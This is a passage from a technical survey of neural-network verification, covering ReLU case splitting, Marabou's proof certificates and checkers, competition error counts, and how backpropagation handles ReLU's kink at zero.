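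*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) bounds the network without using phases or intervals. The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier for proofs about programs. The approach relies on ReLU being Lipschitz continuous with multiple 1, as noted earlier:

|ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)| ≤ |a − b|.

If a and b have the same sign, |ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)| is either |a − b| or 0. If a > 0 ≥ b, it is a, which is at most a − b. ReLU therefore never increases distances. Only the weight matrices can, each by at most its operator norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

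For each pair of classes, the certifier computes the length of the difference between their two rows in the last matrix. It then loops through the earlier matrices, multiplying by each one's operator norm. The Dafny proof shows that after every step the product correctly bounds the part of the network covered so far. The final product limits how fast the gap between the two classes' scores can change as the image changes. If the gap at an image exceeds this product times the size of the permitted change, the second class's score cannot overtake the first's.

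The same calculation works for the small network. Both its weight matrix and its output row have norm √2, so y changes by at most √2 · √2 = 2 times the distance between two inputs. At the centre of the square y is 0, and every point of the square is within √2 of the centre. This gives y ≤ 2√2 ≈ 2.83, slightly better than the relaxation's bound of 3 but still too weak to prove y ≤ 2.5.

The Dafny development takes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard fact about lengths and dot products, as an axiom. The inequality is a proven theorem, so the risk is that the file misstates it, which Dafny would not detect.

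## Checking a solver's case splits on ReLU

The linear relaxation in the previous section gave only y ≤ 3 for the small network, which is too weak to prove y ≤ 2.5. A complete verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the problem on the phase of a ReLU and treating each case separately. Its proof is a tree of cases, which a checker can validate one by one, provided that together they cover every input.

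### How the solver splits

Marabou, a verifier and successor to Reluplex, searches for an input that violates the property. For the claim y ≤ 2.5, a violation is a point with y > 2.5, but Marabou's bounds are non-strict, so it searches for a point with y ≥ 2.5. If there is none, then y < 2.5 everywhere, which is slightly stronger than the claim. The difference would matter for the claim y ≤ 2, because a search for y ≥ 2 would return the point (1, 0), where y is exactly 2 and the claim holds.

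*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the search. The solver receives a query consisting of linear equations, a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and ReLU constraints, each relating a pre-activation z to its output h. For the small network, the equations are the formulas for z₁, z₂ and y, and the bounds on the neurons are the intervals computed earlier.

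Marabou first ignores the ReLU constraints and solves the remaining linear programme with the Simplex algorithm. If the linear programme has no solution, neither does the full query, because removing constraints can only add solutions. If Simplex finds a solution, Marabou checks whether it also satisfies the ReLU constraints. In the small network, Simplex might return x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, z₁ = z₂ = 1, h₁ = h₂ = 1.25 and y = 2.5. These values satisfy every equation and bound but violate both ReLU constraints, since ReLU(1) = 1 and h₁ and h₂ are 1.25.

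Marabou then chooses a ReLU and replaces the query with two subqueries:

- inactive: z ≤ 0 and h = 0;
- active: z ≥ 0 and h = z.

Each subquery has one fewer ReLU constraint and goes through the same steps. The property holds if every branch ends in a linear programme without a solution. A solution that satisfies all the ReLU constraints gives a counterexample.

### Why both cases include zero

A split is sound if every solution of the query is also a solution of at least one subquery. The split above is sound because its two cases cover every z. The cases overlap at z = h = 0, so the solver may examine some inputs twice, but this adds no false solutions because the formulas agree there. Isac and colleagues define ReLU's active phase by z > 0, which puts 0 in the inactive phase, yet their split includes 0 on both sides.

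The two pieces of the binary step function have different values at 0, so closed cases, which both include z = 0, would admit the false pair z = 0, h = 1. A solver using them could return a false counterexample, but it would not miss a real one.

Leaving 0 out of both cases is unsound. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, so the claim that its output is positive for every x between −1 and 1 fails only at x = 0. A solver that used the cases x < 0 and x > 0 would find no violation in either and report that the claim holds.

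Even with this gap, a solver usually catches a violation at a boundary point. If a network's output exceeds a limit there, continuity usually means that it also exceeds the limit at nearby inputs, which the strict cases cover. But if a neuron's incoming weights and bias are all 0, as can happen when someone removes weights to make a network smaller, its pre-activation is 0 for every input. Both strict cases are then empty, so a solver that split on this neuron would "prove" any property.

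### Three leaves that prove y ≤ 2.5

For the small network, suppose the solver splits on the first ReLU. If it is inactive, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂. Since h₂ is at most 2, y cannot reach 2.5 and this branch needs no further split. If the first ReLU is active, the linear programme still has a false solution, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1.5. The solver therefore splits on the second ReLU as well, which gives three leaves in total:

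| Leaf | Formula for y | Sum of non-negative terms | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | h₂ | (2 − h₂) + (h₂ − 2.5) | −0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 2.5) | −0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2(1 − x₁) + (2x₁ − 2.5) | −0.5 |

At any solution, every bracket in the third column would be at least 0. In the last row, 1 − x₁ ≥ 0 because x₁ ≤ 1, and 2x₁ − 2.5 ≥ 0 because the query requires y ≥ 2.5, so the whole sum would also be at least 0. But the variables cancel and leave −0.5, so the leaf has no solution. The same argument works for the other two rows, which completes the proof that y ≤ 2.5 on the whole square.

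Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a sum exists whenever finitely many linear equations and non-strict inequalities have no common solution. The sum reduces to the false statement that a negative number is at least 0. Its multipliers must be non-negative for the inequalities but can have either sign for the equations. Every leaf that a linear solver correctly rules out therefore has a list of multipliers as its certificate, like Gokavarapu's.

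The proof has three leaves, although the network has four phase patterns, because the first leaf covers both phases of the second ReLU. Covering both in one leaf depends on the bound h₂ ≤ 2, which follows from z₂ ≤ 2 and the fact that h₂ is the ReLU of z₂, but not from the equations alone. A checker therefore has to accept a fact about ReLU as well as sums of linear inequalities.

### Wrong answers in competitions and tests

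Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers. The annual competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. The table shows how many incorrect results or missing counterexamples the organizers recorded in the main track. The 2025 counts come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), and the 2026 counts come from Ladner and colleagues. A dash means the tool was not ranked that year.

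| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Agate's developer describes it as an early implementation, so its 955 errors are weak evidence about mature tools. NeuralSAT's 94 errors are more worrying because it finished fourth and solved 2,637 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had 3,164 correct answers and one error. Vibecheck, which came second, had no errors, although its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote the code from instructions.

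These counts measure unsoundness only roughly. They include "fails" answers without a valid counterexample, which do not certify an unsafe network as safe. They can also miss false "holds" answers, because the organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance and can catch such an error only if another tool finds a counterexample.

The two columns for 2025 also show how much the total depends on what counts as a counterexample. The organizers found that rounding could make the same input violate a property on one machine but not on another. Allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ raised the total from 62 to 495, but some of the additional errors may have been correct answers to the exact question, because a point can count as a violation under the tolerance and still satisfy the exact property.

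In 2026 the organizers changed the rule so that a counterexample counts against another tool's "holds" answer only if its input and output meet the stated conditions exactly, with the output computed by a fixed reference program. If the output misses the conditions by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the other tool gets no penalty.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) plants counterexamples in advance, so any "holds" answer on a property with a planted counterexample is known to be wrong. It trains 26 networks to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while classifying most other inputs correctly and robustly. The training makes the planted inputs hard to find with the usual quick searches, so a verifier has to attempt a proof. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, which shows that individual answers need checking even when a verifier has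 a strong competition record.

### The proofs that Marabou produces

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou in 2022, when they knew of no other neural-network verifier that could produce proofs of "holds" answers. The certificate is a proof tree with the same shape as the search tree. Each internal node records a split, and each leaf contains a contradiction vector with one multiplier for each equation.

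In the third leaf of the small network, the equations are

x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0, x₁ − x₂ − z₂ = 0, h₁ + h₂ − y = 0, z₁ − h₁ = 0, z₂ − h₂ = 0.

With the contradiction vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the equations add up to 2x₁ − y = 0. The checker computes the largest value the left side can take, using the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative coefficient. Here that value is 2·1 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the left side cannot be 0. The certificate doesn't need to list multipliers for the bounds, since the signs of the coefficients determine them.

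This format also tolerates small errors in the vector. If rounding changed the second entry to 0.999, the sum would become 1.999x₁ + 0.001x₂ + 0.001z₂ − y = 0. The x₂ and z₂ terms no longer cancel, but because x₂ is at most 1 and z₂ at most 2, the left side is still at most −0.498. The check fails only if the errors are large enough to raise this upper bound to zero or above.

Marabou may tighten bounds thousands of times during a search, and storing a proof of each change would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep two vectors for every variable, which record how its current lower and upper bounds follow from the original bounds and those added by splits. When Marabou tightens a bound, it updates the corresponding vector. If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, subtracting the lower bound's vector from the upper bound's gives the contradiction vector for the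 leaf.

Some bounds, such as h₂ ≤ 2 in the first leaf, depend on the ReLU relation itself. Marabou records these as lemmas, each with the name of a rule and vectors that justify the bounds it started from. Isac and colleagues list five rules for h = ReLU(z):

- if h ≥ c for some c > 0, then z ≥ c;
- if z ≥ c for some c > 0, then h ≥ c;
- if h ≤ c, then z ≤ c;
- if z ≤ c for some c ≤ 0, then h ≤ 0;
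- if z ≤ c for some c > 0, then h ≤ c.

The first rule requires c > 0 because a positive output can only come from the active phase, where z = h. If the rule also allowed c = 0, it would turn h ≥ 0, which is true of every ReLU, into z ≥ 0, and the solver would discard every input with a negative pre-activation. The split, however, must include 0 to be sound. The checker must have the right list of rules in advance, and those rules are part of the trusted base unless someone proves them correct.

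A proof checker starts at the root of the proof tree and confirms that each split corresponds to the two phases of a ReLU in the query. It updates the bounds on the way down, checks the lemmas, and tests the contradiction vector at each leaf. It does not need to run Simplex or decide where to split.

Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned "holds" for 113 of the 180 queries, with proofs containing more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The average proof had about 13,000 leaves, far below the exponential worst case of one leaf for each of the 2 × 10⁹⁰ phase patterns. This average covers only queries that Marabou proved, so it may understate the size of proofs for harder properties.

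The checker rejected 77 leaves, about one in 19,000. A single rejected leaf makes a proof incomplete, and 16 of the 113 proofs had at least one. Isac and colleagues passed the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose SMT solver, which showed in under 20 seconds each that none had a solution. Marabou's answers were therefore right, even though its contradiction vectors were wrong. This repair adds cvc5 to the trusted base unless it supplies a proof of its own.

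Producing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking one was usually much faster than solving the query. The experiments left out some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, which did not yet produce proofs. Marabou also simplified queries before the search, but the proofs do not cover this preprocessing.

### A checker with a soundness proof

The 2022 checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could contain bugs or make rounding errors. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, replaced it with a checker that they proved correct. Imandra is both a programming language, based on a subset of OCaml, and a proof assistant, so the proof applies directly to the program that checks certificates. Imandra also uses exact arithmetic, so rounding cannot make the checker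 accept a bad leaf.

The main theorem is that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the query has no solution. The proof is by induction over the tree, and at a leaf it uses only the easy direction of Farkas' lemma, that a valid certificate rules out a solution. A solution would make every equation's expression equal 0 and every inequality's expression at least 0, so their weighted sum could not be negative. The checker's soundness doesn't depend on the harder direction, that every system without a solution has a certificate, though this matters to the solver. The Imandra proof for the leaves is still nearly 200 lines long, including supporting lemmas.

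At each split, the induction needs a proof that the two subqueries cover the original query. Desmartin and colleagues use a third variable for each ReLU, aux = h − z, which is never negative. The inactive case sets h = 0 and z ≤ 0, and the active case sets aux = 0 and z ≥ 0. Setting aux to 0 enforces h = z by changing only bounds, so all subqueries can share the same list of equations.

The covering proof starts from a solution of the original query. If z < 0, then h = 0 and the solution satisfies the inactive case. If z ≥ 0, then h = z, so aux = 0 and the solution satisfies the active case. The proof includes z = 0 in the active case, although it also fits the inactive case. In Imandra, most of this step consists of confirming, variable by variable, that the solution lies within the updated bounds.

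The covering lemma holds only if the three variables belong to one ReLU. A faulty proof tree could otherwise split on unrelated variables and lose solutions that fit neither case, so the checker looks up each ReLU split in the query's list of constraints before accepting it. It also accepts splits on a single variable, such as x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₁ ≥ 0.5, which overlap at the cut in the same way.

The checker supports ReLU and the identity function. Desmartin and colleagues expect other piecewise-affine functions, including max pooling, to be fairly straightforward to add. Smooth functions are harder because Marabou approximates them and does not produce proofs for the approximations.

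Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two sets of queries. One concerns a network with 137 ReLUs that predicts collisions between two vehicles, and the other a robot controller with 32 ReLUs:

| | Vehicle collisions | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs produced by Marabou | 293 | 213 |
| Proofs smaller than 5 MB, which they checked | 276 | 180 |
| Average time for Marabou to solve a query | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
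| Average time for the C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average time for the Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof. The Imandra checker took almost five times as long as Marabou needed to find the answer, and hundreds to thousands of times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as ordinary lists, which is wasteful when most entries are 0. Better data structures might make the checker much faster without weakening the theorem. The test left out the 50 proofs that were 5 MB or bigger, so the times are little guide to how long large proofs would take.

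For the experiment, Desmartin and colleagues also turned off Marabou's ReLU bound-tightening lemmas. The Imandra program can process these lemmas, but its soundness proof does not yet cover them. The five rules have short proofs on paper, so the remaining work is probably to prove that the program applies them correctly throughout the tree. Desmartin and colleagues call the lemmas key to verifying larger networks. Without them, a solver may have to split more often, as it would in the small network if it had no bound on h₂.

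The theorem covers only the query, which another program prepares from the network file before the search begins. That program turns the network into equations and computes initial bounds for the pre-activations and outputs. As with the encoding that uses a 0-or-1 variable, a bound that is too narrow would leave some inputs unchecked. A tool can also misread the property. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's old format for writing properties had no well-defined syntax, so each tool had its own parser and accepted slightly different files. The version introduced in 2026 has a formal grammar, which reduces this risk.

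### Smaller proofs and other formats

Larger networks will need more compact proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing a complete proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network, because the proof tree grows with every split. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks Marabou's proofs in two steps. It first removes lemmas that the final contradictions don't need, then removes unnecessary dependencies between the remaining lemmas, though the second step saves less. The paper leaves checked proofs of the bound-tightening lemmas to future work.

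*PICID* (2025) translates Marabou's proofs into Alethe, a proof format for SMT solvers, so that Alethe checkers can read them. Each leaf becomes a Farkas step followed by logical steps that combine it with the other cases. Marabou tests each contradiction vector before writing it to the file. If the test fails, Marabou marks the leaf for an external solver with more reliable arithmetic. That solver can either repair the proof or show that the answer was wrong.

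Proofs can also shorten the search, which is the purpose of the clause learning in *PICID*. The contradiction in a leaf may depend on only a few of the phases chosen on the way to it. In the small network, for example, the contradiction in the first leaf depends on the first ReLU being inactive but not on the phase of the second. A solver that records this can skip every later branch in which the first ReLU is inactive.

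Users may have to give up some speed to get a certificate. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), proof production works with only some of the solver's features. Marabou is also absent from the rankings of the 2025 and 2026 competitions, where the best tools combined linear bounds computed on GPUs with case splits. Both competition reports list mandatory proofs for "holds" answers as a long-term goal. A proof from one of the leading tools would have to justify the linear bounds at each leaf and the splits that lead to it.

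## The derivative of ReLU at zero

The two pieces of ReLU have the same value at 0 but different slopes, 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The derivative at 0 would be the limit of

(ReLU(h) − ReLU(0))/h

as h approaches 0. For positive h this quotient is h/h = 1, and for negative h it is 0/h = 0. The one-sided limits differ, so ReLU has no derivative at 0. At every other point it has one, which is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x.

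Training software still needs a value for ReLU′(0). *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin et al., 2021) reports that PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all use 0. Nobody can prove this value correct, because ReLU has no derivative at 0. The univalence proof in the Coq record doesn't justify it either, since it compares the values of the pieces, not their slopes.

### Which guarantees need a derivative

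Output ranges and robustness depend only on the values the network computes, so the claim y ≤ 2.5 about the small network is true whatever number the software uses for ReLU′(0). The proof about the car in a crosswind needs no derivative either, because it advances in discrete time steps.

Gradient bounds use derivatives, but often not at the boundary. The gradient of a function is the vector of its slopes in each input direction. On the four regions of the small network, the gradients are (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0), and the longest has length 2. A straight line between two inputs crosses finitely many regions, so y changes by at most twice the distance between the inputs. The Dafny certifier's method gave the same Lipschitz bound without using derivatives.

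Some control certificates need a derivative at every point a system can reach. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that falls as the system moves, much as friction lowers the energy of a pendulum. In continuous time its rate of change is

V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x, u(x)),

where ∇V is the gradient of V, u is the controller and f gives the system's motion. George and colleagues certify such systems by bounding V and V̇ over regions of states. The controller can contain ReLUs without difficulty, because the formula uses only its value. If V contains ReLUs, ∇V may not exist on the boundaries between its pieces, and a trajectory can cross or even follow such a boundary.

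Training a physics-informed network to satisfy a differential equation often requires second derivatives too. ReLU suits these networks badly because a ReLU network is affine on each piece. Its second derivative is 0 wherever it exists, and its slope changes only at the boundaries between pieces. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has second derivative 0 at every x except 0, even though its graph is not a straight line. George and colleagues use smooth functions such as tanh for these networks.

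A claim that training follows the true gradient of the loss, the number that measures a network's errors, also depends on derivatives. A wrong gradient during training may produce a worse network, but verifying a property of the finished network does not require that gradient to be correct, because the verifier checks the network that training produced.

### Derivatives in Isabelle and Lean

Brucker and Stell's Isabelle library has a table of derivatives for the 27 activation functions that act on one number. Each entry maps an input either to a derivative or to None. The ReLU entry returns None at every input, even at 3, where the derivative is 1, because Brucker and Stell require the function to be differentiable everywhere. They reject the binary step function for the same reason. The format would have allowed the ReLU entry to return 0 for negative inputs, 1 for positive inputs and None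 only at 0.

Sigmoid, swish, softsign and the approximate version of GELU have None as their entries in this table, even though they are differentiable everywhere. Swish is v · sigmoid(v), which equals v/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). The library also defines the second formula under the name SiLU and gives a derivative for it. Similarly, Brucker and Stell prove that sigmoid is a special case of the logistic function, whose derivative is in the table.

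The table gives a derivative for only eight of the 27 names, and for one of these, parametric ReLU, it does so only when the slope parameter is 1, which makes the function the identity. A lemma confirms that every derivative in the table is correct. For ReLU the lemma holds trivially, because the table has no derivative to check.

TorchLean goes further and proves a theorem about backpropagation, the algorithm that libraries use to compute gradients. Backpropagation first evaluates the network, then works backwards from the output, multiplying by the slope of each operation. If a value feeds several later operations, the algorithm adds their contributions. In the small network at (1, 0.5), both pre-activations are positive, so both ReLUs have slope 1. The first contributes 1 · (1, 1) and the second 1 · (1, −1), and their sum is (2, 0). This is the gradient of 2x₁, the network's formula wherever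 both pre-activations are positive.

George and colleagues prove that for a graph G, an input x and a vector v of weights on the outputs, backpropagation returns

(DG(x))ᵀ v,

where DG(x) is the matrix of all the partial derivatives of G at x. With one output and v = 1, this is the gradient. The theorem assumes that each operation has a correct derivative rule. For linear layers, tanh, softmax and other smooth operations, George and colleagues prove the rule at every input. For ReLU they prove it only when no relevant coordinate of the input is 0, and for maxima and minima only when there is no tie. As in Isabelle, a missing proof is not evidence of a kink: average pooling is linear, but George and colleagues list it among the operations without one.

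The proof has two stages. The first, which applies even at 0, shows that propagating a small input change forwards through the graph is consistent with propagating output weights backwards. If the software sets ReLU′(0) = s, the forward pass turns a change δ into sδ, the backward pass turns a weight v into sv, and (sδ)v = δ(sv). This equation holds for every s, even s = 7, so it does not show that s is a sensible slope. The second stage relates this calculation to the derivative as defined in calculus, and it requires the condition on ReLU.

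At (0.5, 0.5) the small network's pre-activations are 1 and 0, so the second stage does not apply. Backpropagation still returns (1, 1) + s(1, −1) = (1 + s, 1 − s). With s = 0 this is (1, 1), the gradient on one side of the boundary, and with s = 1 it is (2, 0), the gradient on the other side. Either choice of s gives a reasonable answer here, but this is not always the case.

### Two programs for the same function

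Consider two ways to write the identity function:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and g(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x).

Both functions equal x at every input, so their derivative at 0 is 1. For x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is x − 0 = x, and for x ≤ 0 it is 0 − (−x) = x.

In f, backpropagation gets s from the first term and −s · (−1) = s from the second, for a total of 2s. In g, the first term passes through two ReLUs, both with pre-activation 0, so it contributes s · s and the total is s² + s. The result for f equals the correct value, 1, only if s = 1/2, but then the result for g is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, so no value of s makes both correct. With the usual choice s = 0 both results are 0, and with s = 1 both are 2.

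Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, credit the first formula to Kakade and Lee (2018). They also give an example with a real kink, ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x), which has slope 1/2 to the left of 0 and 1 to the right. At 0, backpropagation with s = 0 returns 0, which is not between the two slopes.

At a boundary, then, the computed derivative depends on how someone wrote the function as well as on the function itself. Bertoin and colleagues exploit this to imitate any s in a library that uses 0. The expression

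ReLU(x) + s(ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + x)

always equals ReLU(x), because the bracket is 0 for every x. At x = 0, however, the library differentiates the bracket as 0 − 0 + 1 and returns s.

Programs that simplify networks before verification or deployment can change the computed derivative without changing any output. For example, replacing ReLU(ReLU(x)) by ReLU(x) changes the computed derivative at 0 from s² to s, unless s is 0 or 1. Replacing f(x) by x changes it from 2s to 1. Proving that a simplification preserves the network's values therefore doesn't prove that it preserves the gradients that software computes.

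### Clarke subdifferentials and conservative fields

The Clarke subdifferential replaces the missing derivative with a set of slopes. At a given point, it contains every limit of the gradients taken at points where the function is differentiable, as those points approach the given one, and everything between those limits. ReLU's gradient is 0 to the left of 0 and 1 to the right, so its Clarke subdifferential at 0 is [0, 1].

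For a continuous piecewise-affine function, *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes the set more simply as the gradients of the pieces that meet at the point and all their weighted averages. At (0.5, 0.5) in the small network, the set is the line segment from (1, 1) to (2, 0). Backpropagation's answer (1 + s, 1 − s) lies on the segment for every s from 0 to 1. For f and g at 0, the set is {1}, which excludes the answers 0 and 2.

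A bound on every vector in a function's Clarke subdifferentials over a region also bounds how fast the function can change there. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) presents Clarke subdifferentials as a tool for finding such bounds. They are hard to compute because the chain rule gives only an inclusion. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, gives the example of |t| − |t|. This function is always 0, so its Clarke subdifferential at 0 is {0}, but treating the terms separately gives [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2].

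In verification, a bound on the derivative can be wider than necessary and still be usable, as long as it contains the true derivative. If a tool gives ReLU the whole slope interval [0, 1] whenever its pre-activation might be 0, it obtains [0, 2] for the derivative of f, which contains the true value, 1. This bound is sound, though loose in the same way as interval bounds on values. Picking a single slope in advance gives a more precise result, but that result can be wrong.

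Conservative fields, which Bolte and Pauwels introduced in 2020, describe what backpropagation computes with single slopes. A conservative field for a function F assigns a set of vectors D(x) to each point x. Apart from some technical conditions, its defining property is about paths. If γ(t) is a path through the input space, then at almost every time t, every vector v in D(γ(t)) satisfies

d/dt F(γ(t)) = v · γ′(t).

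"Almost every" means that the exceptional times have total length 0. For f, we can take D(0) = [0, 2] and D(x) = {1} elsewhere. The path γ(t) = t passes through 0 at a single moment, so the equation may fail at that moment. A path that stays at 0 has γ′(t) = 0, so both sides of the equation are 0 whichever v we use.

Lyapunov certificates need just this property. Suppose V is a ReLU network and the gradient from backpropagation gives V̇(x) ≤ 0 at every state. Along any trajectory, the computed rate can be wrong only on a set of times of total length 0, and V changes continuously, so V cannot rise. This argument assumes exact arithmetic and is not part of TorchLean's theorem. George and colleagues leave the connection between their conventions and generalized derivatives to future work.

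A single gradient from a conservative field carries a weaker guarantee. *MASLA* (2025), which uses such gradients for random sampling, warns that the field can be larger than the Clarke subdifferential. It also notes that the result requires a valid rule for each basic operation and does not automatically cover custom gradient code or programs with branches. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) states that a conservative field contains the Clarke subdifferential if its sets are convex, as in the example, where {1} lies inside [0, 2].

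### Why biases help during training

Training uses derivatives with respect to the weights and biases, with the input held fixed, whereas Lyapunov certificates and bounds on input sensitivity use derivatives with respect to the input. Lee and colleagues show that derivatives with respect to the weights and biases are much better behaved. If every neuron has its own adjustable bias, backpropagation returns the correct derivative at every parameter setting where the network is differentiable.

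Adding biases to f shows why. Let

F(w, b₁, b₂) = ReLU(w + b₁) − ReLU(−w + b₂).

This function is not differentiable at (0, 0, 0), because varying b₁ alone gives ReLU(b₁), which has a kink at 0. With s = 0, backpropagation returns (0, 0, 0), which is the true gradient at nearby settings such as w = 0 and b₁ = b₂ = −0.01, where both ReLUs are inactive. This output therefore lies in the Clarke subdifferential. Lee and colleagues prove that the same holds at every non-differentiable setting if s is 0 or 1.

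The main step of the proof uses the biases in the same way. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is 0 but the network is differentiable. Adjusting the neuron's bias moves the pre-activation through 0, which would produce a kink in the output unless its derivative with respect to that neuron is 0. Backpropagation then multiplies s by 0, so the choice of s has no effect.

The proof also gives a quick test for differentiability. The network is not differentiable at a setting exactly when some neuron's pre-activation is at a kink and backpropagation computes a nonzero derivative with respect to that neuron's output. Without the biases, deciding differentiability is NP-hard in general.

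These theorems do not correct the error in the computed derivative of f with respect to x. Giving f's two ReLUs adjustable biases and then fixing them at 0 does not change the function of x, so the computed derivative is still wrong. The assumption about biases also excludes most convolutional layers, where many neurons share one bias. Lee and colleagues note that their results may not apply to max pooling or to connections that bypass a ReLU.

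### How often a calculation reaches the boundary

A common reply to these examples is that boundary points have measure zero, so a randomly chosen real point lands on one with probability 0. Lee, Yu, Rival and Yang (2020) and Bolte and Pauwels proved that backpropagation is correct outside a set of measure zero for large classes of programs. Bertoin and colleagues state that if the initial weights and the step size are random, then with probability 1 the choice of s never affects any training step.

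The measure-zero argument applies to real kinks in the network's output, but individual ReLUs can have pre-activation 0 far more often. In g, the inner ReLU returns 0 for every x ≤ 0, so the outer one has pre-activation 0 for all of these x. Backpropagation is still correct for x < 0, because it multiplies the outer slope s by the inner slope 0, but TorchLean's condition that no relevant coordinate is 0 fails for all these inputs. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* cites an experiment in which random weights and a random input had a positive probability of giving some ReLU a pre-activation of exactly 0.

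*Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) limits the measure-zero claim to genuine switching boundaries and adds that the claim does not imply that the gradient is differentiable on them. A certificate that covers every state in a region must also cover the points on those boundaries.

Computers can represent only finitely many numbers, and any finite set of real numbers has measure zero. A theorem that holds almost everywhere could therefore fail at every number a computer can use. Lee and colleagues construct such a case by adding up copies of f, with the boundary of each copy at a different representable number. The sum is a straight line of slope 1, but backpropagation computes the wrong slope at every representable input.

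They also prove that, for a given input, a network with a bias at every neuron is non-differentiable at no more than a fraction n/|M| of its possible parameter settings, where n is the total number of kinks in the activation functions and |M| is the number of values each parameter can take. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so this bound is about 7 in 100 million with 32-bit parameters and about 0.5% with 16-bit parameters. With 8-bit parameters the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no information.

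Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a network on the MNIST digits in 32-bit arithmetic, with the same initial weights and the same sequence of data. They set the derivative at zero to s = 0 in one copy and s = 1 in the other. The weights agreed exactly until step 65, when a pre-activation was exactly 0 and the copies diverged abruptly. A repeat run with s = 0 matched the first s = 0 run throughout. In 64-bit arithmetic, the two copies stayed identical.

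They then drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 ReLUs and compared the gradients for s = 0 and s = 1 over the whole dataset:

| Precision | Weight sets where the gradients differed for some batch | Median relative difference in affected batches |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 117 |
| 32 bits | 40% | 25 |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0 |

The relative difference is the length of the difference between the gradients divided by the length of the gradient for s = 0, so the affected gradients changed greatly. However, only 0.05% of batches were affected at 16 bits. The 0.0002% reported for 32 bits cannot be right if 40% of the weight sets were affected, because that would require at least 0.0005% even with one image per batch.

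The 40% is also much higher than Lee and colleagues' limit would suggest. For 768 ReLUs, multiplying n/|M| by MNIST's 60,000 training images gives about 1%. The two results do not conflict, because the limit assumes that backpropagation makes no rounding errors, and rounding can turn a small pre-activation into an exact 0. The limit also counts all 32-bit numbers equally, including very large and very small ones, whereas Bertoin and colleagues drew their weights from a narrow range.

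The choice of s also affected the trained networks. For the image classifier VGG11, values of s more than 0.1 away from 0 lowered accuracy on test images, and s = 0 worked best. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, removed this effect on VGG11's accuracy. These experiments support the libraries' choice of 0 as a practical setting, although ReLU has no derivative at 0.

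A more recent paper, *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026), proves that in floating-point arithmetic a network can produce almost any chosen outputs together with almost any chosen gradients. The result covers smooth activation functions such as tanh as well as ReLU, so the kink at 0 is not the only cause. For instance, a network could give the right answer on every permitted input while backpropagation returns a gradient of 0 everywhere. The proof constructs such networks deliberately, and the paper does not estimate how often training produces one. Even so, the theorem shows that a small computed gradient does not prove that the output is insensitive to its input.

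## ReLU in floating-point arithmetic

Most theorems in the earlier sections are about real numbers, but deployed networks compute with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format, binary32, keeps 24 significant bits. Neighbouring binary32 numbers are about 10⁻⁷ apart just above 1, and 8 apart near 10⁸. When the exact result of an operation falls between two neighbours, the computer normally returns the nearer one.

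### An exact function with an inexact input

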